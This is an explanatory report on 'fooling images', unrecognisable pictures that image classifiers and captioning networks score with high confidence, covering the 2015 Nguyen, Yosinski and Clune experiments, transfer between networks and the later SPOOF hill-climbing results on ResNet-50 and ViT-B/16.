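# Fooling images: pictures people cannot recognise that image classifiers and captioning networks score highly

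## What a fooling image is

A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognise but that an image-recognition network scores as a near-perfect example of a particular thing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune coined the name in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). One of their examples is white noise, like the static on an untuned television. AlexNet, the network they tested, labelled it a lion with over 99% confidence.

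AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. On 50,000 other ImageNet photographs, its median confidence was 60.3%, or 86.7% counting only those it labelled correctly. Its 99% confidence that the static was a lion was therefore higher than its confidence in its label for a typical photograph. AlexNet dates from 2012 and is weak by later standards, but Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, fooled two newer classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, by similar means.

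### From pixels to a confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. AlexNet's input is 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. Layers of weighted sums, with simple nonlinear functions between them, reduce that list to 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little until it is compared with the others.

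The last step, softmax, turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The probability $p_i$ is the classifier's confidence in class $i$.

If a classifier has 1,000 classes and the logit for "lion" is $d$ higher than the other 999, which are all equal, its confidence in "lion" is $e^d/(e^d+999)$. This reaches 99% when $d=\ln(99\times 999)\approx 11.5$. A lead of 6.9 gives only 50%, and 16.1 gives 99.99%. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels. A lion logit of 20 with the others at 8.5 therefore gives 99%, and so does a lion logit of −5 with the others at −16.5, even though every class scores badly in the second case.

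"Confidence" is therefore a slightly unfortunate word. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that the exponential lets a small addition to a logit move the probabilities a long way, and they conclude that a softmax probability is a poor direct measure of how much one should trust the label. (It is not worthless. They also found that it tends to be lower on wrong or unfamiliar inputs than on correctly labelled ones, so it can help to sort inputs even where its value misleads.)

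AlexNet's probabilities also sum to one for any input, and none of its 1,000 outputs stands for "none of these". *GIM* (2020) illustrates the consequence with a softmax classifier trained on three groups of points on a plane. The classifier divides the whole plane among those three groups, so when a fourth group appears elsewhere, it gives the new points one of the three old labels with high confidence. The nearest thing to an abstention is a flat output, 0.1% for each of 1,000 classes. But a flat output is also correct for an image that could equally well be any of the classes, as *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) points out, so it doesn't distinguish such an image from one that belongs to none of them.

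The sum-to-one rule does not explain the whole problem. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. With a softmax output layer, the classifier gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the images. When they replaced the softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, all of which could stay near zero, the rate fell only to 68%.

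### The label given the image, and the image itself

What a classifier estimates is $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the label $y$ given the image $x$. People call such a model discriminative. A separate quantity, $p(x)$, is the probability that the image turns up at all. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Dividing by $p(x)$ removes any information about how rare the image is from the answer. In an invented example with two equally common classes, lions and motorcycles, an ordinary photograph has a density of $10^{-3}$ among lion pictures and $10^{-7}$ among motorcycle pictures. "Lion" is therefore 10,000 times more probable and gets 99.99%. A smear of static with densities of $10^{-36}$ and $10^{-40}$ also gets 99.99% for "lion" because the ratio is the same, even though practically no picture of either kind looks like this.

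Even that assumes the classifier has the densities right. Where it has seen no data, training gives it no information about them. Hechtlinger and colleagues show this on a classic small dataset of three iris species, described by the lengths of two flower parts. Two standard methods, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, both drew sensible borders where there were flowers. Further out, the support vector machine gave almost the entire plane to one species, while nearest neighbours divided it into a strip with a half-plane on each side. Both methods gave labels there probabilities near one, which the data did not justify.

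A model of $p(x)$ is called an image prior. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a network with access to one could lower its confidence whenever $p(x)$ was low. They could not test the idea because the generative models of the time could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

### Searching for a high score

Static that scores 99% as a lion does not turn up by luck; someone has to look for it. One way is to make random changes to an image and keep those that raise the score, which requires nothing from the network except its output. The other way uses the gradient with respect to the image. For each of the 154,587 input numbers, the gradient gives the rate at which the confidence in the chosen class $c$ would change if that number rose a little. Backpropagation, the algorithm that networks use in training, computes all these rates in one backward pass. One then takes a small step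 of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps, and repeats:

$$x\leftarrow x+\epsilon\,\nabla_x\,p(y=c\mid x)$$

To make a fooling image, researchers change the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights and keeps the photographs fixed. The same procedure, called activation maximisation, is used to find out what a part of a network responds to.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) bases its account of image generation on splitting the joint probability of an image $x$ and a label $y$ into two factors, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The $p(x)$ factor moves the search towards images that look real, and $p(y\mid x)$ moves it towards images that the classifier scores highly. The update has no $p(x)$ term, so in this account a search for a fooling image gives $p(x)$ zero weight.

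### Recognisers other than classifiers

In this report, a "recogniser" is any network that rates how well an image fits a label or a text. Besides classifiers, two other kinds matter here.

A captioning network takes an image and writes a description of it word by word. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the image and the words so far. The probability it gives to a fixed caption, such as "a red car on a street", can therefore serve as a score for any image, and one can search for images that raise that score. The 2016 paper describes such a search with LRCN, a captioning network that receives an image only as AlexNet's output. The search often produced reasonable pictures, but it also produced fooling images, which people could not recognise but which scored highly for the caption.

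An image-text matcher scores an image against a whole text at once rather than word by word. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It turns the image and the text into vectors of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Training raises the cosine for images and texts that belong together and lowers it for pairs that do not. Because the cosine for one text does not depend on any other text, an image can in principle score badly against every text, which softmax rules out.

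### Two conditions, and a borderline case

An image is a fooling image for some target, a class or a caption, if

- people who do not know the target fail to recognise it in the image, and
- a recogniser gives the image a high score for it.

The definition covers images made by any method, but it is specific to a recogniser, so the same picture can be a fooling image for one network and not for another. The word "high" is imprecise. Nguyen and colleagues mostly reported images at 99% or more, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues counted any probability above 50% as an error. A sensible yardstick is the score that the same recogniser gives real pictures of the target, which also works for captions and cosine similarities.

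Goodfellow and colleagues also connect fooling images with the older idea of a "rubbish class" of degenerate inputs that a person would put in none of the categories. The two ideas differ slightly, because a network fails on a rubbish input if it is confident of any class, while a search for a fooling image usually targets one class, which is harder.

Whether people recognise an image can depend on whether they have been told its label. AlexNet scored one of the 2014 images as a baseball, though it shows only red stitching on a white background and no ball. Nguyen and colleagues thought that nobody would call it a baseball unprompted, but that a person given the label could fairly easily see the reason for the score. It is a fooling image under the definition above, which depends on what people make of the picture before they hear the answer. If the test were whether people accept the label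 when someone offers it, a fair number of the published images would no longer qualify. Some, such as a chain-link fence or a computer keyboard, resemble their labels so strongly that they might not qualify even under the definition used here.

### What a fooling image is not

Fooling images are most closely related to adversarial examples, which are recognisable images changed slightly so that a network mislabels them. For example, a network can label an altered photograph of a lion as a library, though people still see the same lion. Goodfellow and colleagues changed one ImageNet classifier's label for a photograph by moving each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Unlike an adversarial example, a fooling image usually has no correct label among the classes. Gupta and colleagues consider this the worse failure in some respects, because the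 high score occurs in a region of possible images that has no connection with natural ones.

An adversarial patch is a visible, often garish region that someone prints or pastes into a scene so that a classifier gives the whole picture a target label of their choosing. People can still recognise the rest of the scene, for example a kitchen table with an odd sticker on it. If one crops the photograph to the sticker and the score for the target label stays high, the sticker may well be a fooling image, provided that people do not see the target in it.

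Fooling images differ from ordinary photographs of things outside the classifier's list, which people recognise at once. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines an out-of-distribution image for ImageNet as one that contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Most fooling images fit that definition, but so do these ordinary photographs. Hechtlinger and colleagues gave the classifier Inception-v4 the famous picture of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston. Its top label was "volleyball" at 38%, and its top five, all related to sport, added up to 78%. ImageNet has no class for boxing, so these were reasonable guesses.

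The same paper also tested eleven paintings by Jackson Pollock, which are harder to categorise. Seven of them scored above 50% for a single class, such as "ant", "poncho" or "spider web". Presumably nobody sees an ant there, and nobody had searched for a high score. These seven count as fooling images if the threshold is 50%, but may not if it is 99%.

Before calling such a score a mistake, one should check that the object is absent. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through samples from the test sets that researchers use as out-of-distribution images for ImageNet. In three of these sets, more than half the pictures they checked contained an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In one picture, labelled as a flying fox, the better of two networks had correctly identified the oranges in the background.

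Plain random noise looks just like the "lion" image, but large classifiers respond to it differently. When Hechtlinger and colleagues gave Inception-v4 a hundred images of noise, the top class, "kite", averaged 8.4%. That is about eighty times an even share, but by the formula above it corresponds to a lead of about 4.5, not 11.5 (the figure is approximate because the other classes were not level). Classifiers also tend to put noise images in a few classes rather than spread them evenly. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports the labels, but not the confidences, that four ImageNet networks gave to 1,000 noise images each. None of the 4,000 labels was "lion". One network labelled 98.9% of the images doormats, another labelled 99.3% of them chain mail, and the remaining two favoured prayer rugs and window screens.

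Small classifiers are the exception. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a digit classifier gave noise an average confidence of 91%. Having few classes cannot be the whole reason, because a classifier with a hundred classes still gave noise 77%. With these classifiers, an image can meet both conditions without a search, but only for some target classes. Goodfellow and colleagues found that 45.3% of the noise images that fooled a digit classifier were classified as fives and none as eights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, about half were classified as frogs and none as aeroplanes. They had to search briefly to get an aeroplane. A single gradient step from a fresh sample of noise produced one 24.7% of the time, and the same method always worked for frogs and trucks.

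## The 2015 experiments that produced fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues said they had hoped to make pictures that people would recognise, but their experiments produced fooling images instead. Nguyen and Clune worked at the University of Wyoming, in a laboratory that studied evolutionary algorithms, and Yosinski was at Cornell. They posted the paper in December 2014, revised it until April 2015 and published it at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, where it won a community award for best paper.

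They had good reason for the hope. On the website PicBreeder, visitors choose the computer-generated images they like from a set, and the site makes slightly altered copies for the next round. Over many rounds, visitors had bred pictures of recognisable objects and named them. When Nguyen and colleagues showed some of these pictures to AlexNet, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The site's drawing method could therefore produce pictures that both people and AlexNet recognised, at least when a person chose which images to keep. In the new experiments, a network made that choice instead.

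The experiments used two networks. One was the pretrained AlexNet supplied with Caffe, a free software package. Its top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, compared with 40.7% for the original AlexNet. The other was LeNet, a much smaller network that reads handwritten digits. It was trained on MNIST's 60,000 greyscale training images, each 28 by 28 pixels, and misread 0.94% of the test digits. The experiments included LeNet to check that the results did not depend on one network or dataset.

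### One champion for every class

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies some of them with random changes, scores the copies and keeps the best. In these experiments the candidates were images, and each image's score, called its fitness, was the network's confidence that the image belonged to a particular class.

The obvious way to get an image for each of 1,000 classes is to run 1,000 searches. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as a way to find many good solutions of different kinds in one run. The algorithm keeps an archive with a slot for each kind of solution and stores the best one found so far in each slot. In the fooling experiments there was one slot per class. If $A_c$ is the image in the slot for class $c$, and $p_c(x)$ is the network's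 confidence in class $c$ for an image $x$, the loop is:

1. Generate some random images. Fill each slot $A_c$ with the image that has the highest $p_c$.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random and make a copy $x'$ with random changes.
3. Run $x'$ through the network, which gives its confidence in every class at once.
4. For every class $c$ where $p_c(x')>p_c(A_c)$, replace the image in that slot with $x'$.
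5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 departs from the general algorithm by letting each new image compete for every slot. In Mouret and Clune's example of robot designs, each slot stands for a combination of height and weight, so a new robot competes only with the current champion of its own size. An image has a confidence score for every class, so it can compete for all 1,000 slots. Early in a run, when the champions have low confidence scores, one image could take several slots. This should be rare later on, because the scores sum to one and no two classes can both exceed 50%.

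Searching for all the classes together can also help each search, because an altered copy of the best "starfish" so far may score higher as a "goldfish" than anything in the goldfish slot. Mouret and Clune cite a companion study by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each slot than separate searches did. The choice of algorithm seems not to have mattered much for fooling, however. Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving images for a single target led to the same results, though they do not show the data, and that MAP-Elites needed less computing.

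### Evolving the pixels

The algorithm also needs an encoding, which is a way of describing an image. The direct encoding is a list of pixel values, with 784 numbers for a digit image. For ImageNet, the authors evolved images of 256 by 256 pixels with three numbers per pixel (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 numbers per image. Every number starts at a random value between 0 and 255, so the first images are pure static. To alter a copy, the algorithm picks each number with a probability of 10% and shifts the ones it has picked by a random amount. That probability halves every 1,000 generations, where a generation is one round of copying and scoring.

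LeNet was very easy to fool this way. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced, for each of the ten digits, an image that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99%. The images still looked like static. According to *Fooling Code*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's instructions for the paper's software, 200 generations take about five minutes on a four-core computer.

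The researchers suspected that MNIST was too small. A network can overfit a small training set, learning accidental details of those images rather than the general features of each digit. AlexNet's training set was about twenty times larger, which let them test this suspicion.

The scoring was also stricter. AlexNet's input is 227 pixels wide, so the researchers cut five crops from each 256-pixel image, one from the centre and one from each corner. They added the mirror image of each crop and averaged the confidence over all ten. The corner crops are up to 29 pixels apart in each direction, so a pattern that worked only in one exact position would have scored poorly.

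The direct search did much worse against AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, and only 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image with confidence of 99% or more. The static that AlexNet labelled a lion came from this search.

The low median is weak evidence that a large dataset protects a network, because the search may have stopped making progress while there were still fooling images to find. At the start, a copy differs from its parent in about 19,700 of the 196,608 numbers. By generation 10,000, after ten halvings of the mutation rate, it differs in about 19. From generation 15,000 onwards the average is 0.6 or less, so more than half of the copies are identical to their parents. If the program followed the schedule described in the paper, the last quarter of the run could hardly have improved anything.

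The gradient search described below gives a better reason to doubt that AlexNet was safe from fooling images. Like random mutation, it changed pixels directly, but it reached scores of 99.99% for the classes tested. This shows that high-scoring images existed and that random mutation mostly failed to find them.

### Evolving patterns

The second encoding was the one behind PicBreeder. A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Running it once for every pixel draws the whole image. Each node applies one of four functions to its inputs: a sine, a Gaussian (a bell curve), a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) or a straight line. As a made-up example, let both coordinates run from −1 to 1 and set the brightness to

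$$v(x,y)=\sin\left(20y+5e^{-4x^2}\right)$$

The sine of $y$ gives about six horizontal stripes. The Gaussian of $x$ bends them all in the middle, equally on the left and the right. Changing the 20 to 30 fits about three more stripes into the picture. With the direct encoding, the same change would need thousands of coordinated mutations.

The evolutionary algorithm can mutate the CPPN's weights, connections and node functions, rather than the pixels. The CPPNs start with no hidden nodes (nodes between the input and the output) and gain them over time, so a run produces simple patterns before complicated ones.

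LeNet classified CPPN images as digits with 99.99% confidence after only a few generations. The images had more strokes than the static did, but people could not read them as digits either. Certain patterns still recurred across 50 further independent runs. Images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. Images for "3" and "8" often resembled each other, which the researchers explained by noting that a 3 and its mirror image together make an 8.

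CPPNs were also far better than direct encoding at fooling AlexNet. Over five runs, the median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as the direct search had. Many images scored 99.99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues reported that a run of 1,000 images took about four days on 128 processor cores, which was a lot of computing for the time.

AlexNet's median confidence of 88.11% for the evolved images is slightly above its median for photographs it labelled correctly, 86.7%, and far above its median for those it got wrong, 33.7%. The comparison slightly favours the evolved images, since a long search had selected them for high confidence. It still rules out the simplest remedy, a confidence threshold, because one high enough to reject half of the evolved images would also have rejected more than half of the photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly.

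According to Nguyen and colleagues, people given no labels would not have named the target classes, but many of the images contained some of the target's features. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" had a grid of button-like shapes. The researchers attributed this to the search for high confidence, which has to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not all of the object's features.

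The search produced very different patterns for different classes, which surprised the researchers. Adversarial examples switch a network's label so easily that the search might have settled on one pattern and adjusted it imperceptibly for each class. Within a run, related classes tended to have similar images, partly because those images had common ancestors in the archive. For example, three types of lizard shared one kind of pattern, and three types of small, fluffy dog shared another. But a separate run found different patterns for the same animals, so a single class in a single network can evidently have many unrelated fooling images.

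PicBreeder shows that CPPNs can draw recognisable objects, so a limit in the drawing method cannot explain why most of these images are unrecognisable. The difference is that people selected the images on PicBreeder, whereas the algorithm selected them by the classifier's scores. The comparison is not perfect, because PicBreeder's visitors could follow whatever looked promising, while the algorithm had 1,000 fixed targets. A search for "lion" might not find a lion even though a CPPN can draw one. The searches did occasionally produce recognisable images, and the paper shows several beside photographs of the objects they resemble.

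The authors also entered a selection of the images in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming that accepted 35.5% of its submissions. The judges accepted the images and gave them an award. According to Nautilus, the judges learned only weeks later that an algorithm had made the images.

### Following the gradient

The remaining search used gradient ascent instead of evolution. It started from the average of the ImageNet photographs, with a little random noise added, and followed the gradient of AlexNet's confidence in the chosen class until that confidence reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both kinds of evolved image.

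Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had used almost the same method in 2013 to see what a network had learned about each class, and their images contained recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. They had not reported how confidently the network classified those images, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure, with minor changes, to find out.

The earlier images were more recognisable because of a regulariser, an extra rule that discourages certain kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues tried several such rules. The simplest, L2 decay, shrinks the image slightly towards the average photograph at every step. If $z$ is the difference between the current image and the average, $\epsilon$ the step size and $\gamma$ a small constant, each step is

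$$z\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,z+\epsilon\,\nabla_z\,p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the confidence in the target class. With $\gamma=0.01$, a feature that the gradient does not keep renewing loses half its strength in about 69 steps. The same step can be rewritten as

$$z\leftarrow z+\epsilon\,\nabla_z\left(p_c-\frac{\gamma}{2\epsilon}\lVert z\rVert^2\right)$$

so the search is really climbing a different hill, which rewards confidence but charges for distance from the average photograph. That charge acts as a very crude image prior. It treats an image as implausible to the extent that its pixels depart from the average, with no regard to what they depict.

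*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives the settings and shows what each did to the images:

- With L2 decay alone, at $\gamma=0.01$, the images were more recognisable and the average confidence was 98.59%.
- The next version used a weaker decay, $\gamma=0.001$, and added two rules. One blurred the image very slightly after each step, which suppresses fine grain. The other found the fifth of the pixels that were closest to the average and reset them to it, which gave somewhat sparser pictures.
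- The last version blurred a little more and took smaller steps. Many classes then never reached 99%, but some of the pictures were clearer.

Smaller steps make the regularisation stronger because $\epsilon$ is in the denominator of the penalty. Each step applies the same decay and blur but a smaller gradient update.

The regularised images show that a recognisable picture can score highly. Their average of 98.59% is still well above the 86.7% for correctly labelled photographs. Plain gradient ascent does nothing to favour recognisable images, and it usually finds unrecognisable ones. Adding new random noise to the same average photograph led the search to a different image for the same class.

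*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) took the group's work on recognisable images further. In the NVIDIA interview *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune say that people can guess the class from the new images in nearly every case. They add that this does not solve the fooling problem, since unrecognisable images can still activate the same output.

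### Repeated patterns, dogs and cats

Many of the CPPN images repeat one motif. CPPNs tend to draw repeating patterns, so the authors checked whether the repetition contributed to the score. They removed some copies by hand and ran the images through AlexNet again. In many cases the confidence fell, but only slightly.

Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than an object's overall structure. Real remote controls have a limited number of buttons, so if a network had learned their structure, its confidence should have fallen as more buttons appeared. Simonyan and colleagues' images, which have fox ears scattered all over them, support the same interpretation.

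The size of the drop is hard to interpret, though, because large changes in the logits barely affect softmax confidences near 100%. If the other 999 classes have equal logits, a fall from 99.99% to 99% means that the target class's logit has lost 4.6 points of its 16.1-point lead over them, more than a quarter. The extra copies may have mattered more than the confidences suggest, and logits would have been the better measurement.

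AlexNet was hardest to fool with images meant to pass as dogs or cats. These animals make up most of a band of 130 ImageNet classes in which the CPPN images scored conspicuously low. The authors offer two explanations, and both could be true.

One is the amount of training data. With so many breeds in the dataset, AlexNet had seen far more dogs than, say, cars. It may therefore have overfitted less on dogs and be harder to fool about them. If so, larger datasets should reduce the problem. (This has to be an effect of the group as a whole, because a single breed has about as many photographs as any other class, roughly 1,300.)

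The other explanation is competition between breeds. If a pattern raises AlexNet's logits for ten similar breeds equally, softmax cannot give any of them more than 10%, however strongly the pattern raises them. An image that scores high for a Japanese spaniel has to score low for a Blenheim spaniel, which is hard to tell apart from it. On this account, more classes make high scores harder to reach.

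If the breeds were merely competing, AlexNet could have assigned nearly all its confidence for a meaningless pattern to dogs, even though each breed scored low. The low scores would then not protect anyone who only wanted to know whether a picture contained a dog. Adding up the confidences of all the dog breeds for each image would largely settle which explanation is right. A total near 100% would favour competition, while a low total would favour the explanation based on the data. The paper doesn't report these totals. The three fluffy dogs show that the search could sometimes separate closely related breeds, but three breeds from one run are too few to show much about the whole band.

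### From one network to another

To find out whether fooling images exploit quirks of a single network or something that different networks share, the researchers evolved CPPN images for one network and tested them on another. In some pairs, the networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers also paired AlexNet with GoogLeNet, a later and more accurate design trained on the same photographs.

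| Images evolved for | Shown to | Same top label | Same top label, both at 99% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first copy | AlexNet, second copy | 65.9% | 7.2% |
| AlexNet, second copy | AlexNet, first copy | 62.8% | 5.0% |
| LeNet, first copy | LeNet, second copy | 48.7% | 27.3% |
| LeNet, second copy | LeNet, first copy | 43.3% | 27.3% |
| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% | not reported |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not reported |

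The text of *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the threshold for the last column as 99.99%, but its table and caption both give 99%. The lower figure is safer to use.

The labels carried over to a second network far more often than expected by chance. Each ImageNet search produced 1,000 images for 1,000 classes, so random labelling would agree on about 0.1% of them, and even 17.3% is over a hundred times that. Agreement between the two copies of LeNet is less impressive than it looks, because with only ten digits, chance would give about 10%.

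High confidence carried over to a second network much less often than the label did. Only about 6% of the images evolved for one copy of AlexNet had the same top label with at least 99% confidence on both copies. That figure somewhat understates how well confidence carried over, since in the main experiment fewer than half of the images reached 99% even on the network they were evolved for. But when two networks of the same design agreed on a label, the original network was more confident in 88.5% to 98.0% of cases. The images were partly tuned to their own network, and at a 99% threshold many that kept their label would not count as fooling images for the second network.

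Fewer images kept their label with LeNet than with AlexNet, but more of them kept a very high score. Images for the digits 9, 6 and 2 transferred best, and independent runs had produced similar designs for each of these digits. This suggests the search had found features that any LeNet trained on those digits would learn.

Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, also ran an informal test outside the laboratory. He pointed an object-recognition app on his phone at the wavy lines that AlexNet had labelled a starfish, and the app labelled them a starfish too. His phone saw the image at an angle, under different lighting and with some of the surroundings in view. In NVIDIA's account he pointed the phone at a computer screen, while Nautilus mentions the surrounding paper. The result is striking because the image had evolved on another network, but the test used only one app, and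 the accounts name only one label.

Two copies of AlexNet gave the same top label to about two thirds of the images, but AlexNet and GoogLeNet disagreed on roughly four out of five. These measurements support a weaker version of what Clune told Nautilus, that "these neural networks all kind of agree what a school bus looks like", including many things that no person would call a school bus. The disagreement between networks did not offer much protection against a search that took it into account. Images evolved against the average score of three networks could still fool the group for many classes.

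## Fooling images against newer classifiers

Searches also find fooling images for classifiers newer than AlexNet, sometimes with less work. The most direct evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who reran both of the 2015 evolutionary searches on AlexNet and on two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, trained on the same ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, from 2015, is a convolutional network like AlexNet, meaning that it slides small filters across the image, but it has 50 layers instead of eight. ViT-B/16, from 2020, is a transformer that cuts the image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes how each square relates to the others.

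### Rerunning the 2015 searches

The rerun on AlexNet came close to the original results. Median confidence was 90.81% for CPPN patterns (88.11% in 2015) and 25.89% for directly encoded static (21.59% in 2015). The rerun used AlexNet weights from torchvision, a library of pretrained networks, so the 2015 results did not depend on the copy of AlexNet supplied with Caffe.

With the 2015 settings, the CPPN search used about 2,000 queries per class and the direct search about 8,000, where one query means running one image through the classifier. Gupta and colleagues then raised the budget to 50,000 for both. Each cell in the table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes, with the share of classes fooled in brackets. The last row is SPOOF, the group's own method.

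| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2015 budget | 2,000 | 90.81% (93.44%) | 51.62% (87.00%) | 79.48% (93.94%) |
| CPPN, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.15% (98.72%) | 81.82% (97.12%) | 92.41% (99.68%) |
| Direct, 2015 budget | 8,000 | 25.89% (65.40%) | 28.67% (81.34%) | 95.08% (100%) |
| Direct, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.91% (99.14%) | 79.51% (96.44%) | 99.49% (100%) |
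| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% (89.12%) | 98.02% (96.04%) | 99.61% (100%) |

Many classes must have counted as fooled at a confidence well below one half, because the direct search on AlexNet fooled 65.40% of classes with a median confidence of only 25.89%. Presumably the target class only had to be the classifier's top label. The median confidences are therefore a better guide than the fooling rates to how many of these pictures are fooling images in the strict sense.

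The direct search's median on AlexNet rose from 25.89% to 99.91% when the search was rerun with more images per generation and more generations. This counts against Nguyen and colleagues' suspicion that a larger training set had protected AlexNet from static. High-scoring static existed for nearly every class, but the original search stopped before reaching it. The rerun doesn't show which change mattered, though extra generations alone would have done little if mutations died out as they did in 2015. ViT-B/16 is further evidence against the suspicion, because it was trained on the same photographs as AlexNet and the direct search brought it to 95.08% on the original budget.

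### One colour value at a time

SPOOF is much simpler than either evolutionary search. It takes a classifier $f$, a target class $c$ and a number of tries $T$, which was 50,000 for ImageNet:

1. Start with a black image $x$, in which every value is 0.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels (red, green or blue).
3. Draw a random number $v$ between 0 and 1. Make a copy $x'$ of the image in which that single colour value is $v$.
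4. Run $x'$ through the classifier. If $f_c(x')>f_c(x)$, so that confidence in the target class has risen by any amount, replace $x$ with $x'$. Otherwise throw the copy away.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all $T$ tries are gone.

Programmers call this hill climbing. It needs only the classifier's confidence in one class, not a gradient or a population of images. Each class gets its own search, unlike in MAP-Elites.

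Each change that SPOOF keeps has only a tiny effect. If AlexNet's logits were all equal for the black canvas, a final confidence of 96.85% would, by the softmax formula, require the target's logit to lead the others by about 10.3. SPOOF changed 2.35% of the pixels on AlexNet, or at least 1,179 pixels, so an average change would add less than 0.01 to that lead. The search works because the classifier's confidence responds smoothly enough for such small gains to add up.

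SPOOF changed 1.25% of the pixels on ResNet-50 and 3.62% on ViT-B/16. The paper does not make clear whether these percentages count whole pixels or separate colour values. For ResNet-50, the change is either about 630 pixels or about 1,900 colour values, and in both cases the picture is a black square with scattered coloured dots. The image is sparse partly because the budget of 50,000 random picks reaches only about 28% of its 150,528 colour values.

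SPOOF's mean confidence was far below the medians in the table on AlexNet (75.42%) and ResNet-50 (79.53%) because its search got stuck on some classes. It failed to produce fooling images for about 11% of classes on AlexNet and 4% on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16 it succeeded on every class, with a mean of 99.41%. With the same 50,000 queries per class, the direct evolutionary search reached a higher mean than SPOOF on AlexNet (93.76%) but a lower one on ResNet-50 (71.52%). SPOOF's clearest advantage is speed. It took 12 minutes to go through all 1,000 classes on AlexNet, compared with almost two hours for the direct search and 74 hours for the CPPN search on the larger budget.

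Gupta and colleagues also tried other starting canvases. A white canvas worked nearly as well as a black one but took somewhat longer. A canvas of random static worked worst. That is unsurprising if one recalls that the climb never touches about 72% of the colour values, so most of the original static is still there at the end. ResNet-50 held out best from this start, and ViT-B/16 was again the easiest to fool. (One sentence in the paper attributes ResNet-50's resistance to the black canvas instead. This looks like a slip, since ResNet-50's median from a black canvas was 98.02%, and the paper's list of contributions attributes the resistance to images that start as noise.)

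On LeNet, the digit network, SPOOF reached 99.68% within 500 queries and changed 21.08% of the pixels, or about 165 of 784. It therefore kept roughly one in three of the changes it tried. Retraining the ImageNet classifiers on fooling images mostly just delayed SPOOF.

The test was easier in one respect than the 2015 test, which averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten shifted or mirrored crops. SPOOF, as described, scores the image in one fixed position. It is an open question whether its dots would still fool a classifier after a shift of a few pixels.

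### Whether the transformer is the easiest to fool

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ViT-B/16 is the most susceptible of the three networks. Their evidence is good for searches that change pixels directly. With the 2015 budget, the direct search reached 95.08% on ViT-B/16 and less than 30% on the other two. Under SPOOF, ViT-B/16 passed a median of 95% after 13,700 queries, about a quarter of the budget.

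With CPPN patterns, AlexNet's median was instead higher than ViT-B/16's, on both the original budget (90.81% against 79.48%) and the larger one (99.15% against 92.41%). AlexNet's median was also slightly higher for the direct search on the larger budget, though ViT-B/16 had the higher mean. ViT-B/16 had the highest share of classes fooled in every row of the table, but its lead in the top row was only half a percentage point. It is therefore fair to call ViT-B/16 the easiest to fool with static or dots, but too broad to call it the easiest to fool in general.

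The paper also describes ResNet-50 as consistently the hardest to fool with the 2015 methods. This is true for both CPPN runs and the longer direct run, but AlexNet scored slightly lower in the direct run with the original budget. AlexNet also had the lowest median under SPOOF.

The comparison includes only one transformer, and the three networks differ in training as well as design, so the results are weak evidence about transformers in general. The networks may also differ in their usual confidence on photographs. A fair ranking would compare each network's fooling score with its score on real pictures, but the paper's tables contain only the fooling scores.

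### Why five pixels were too few

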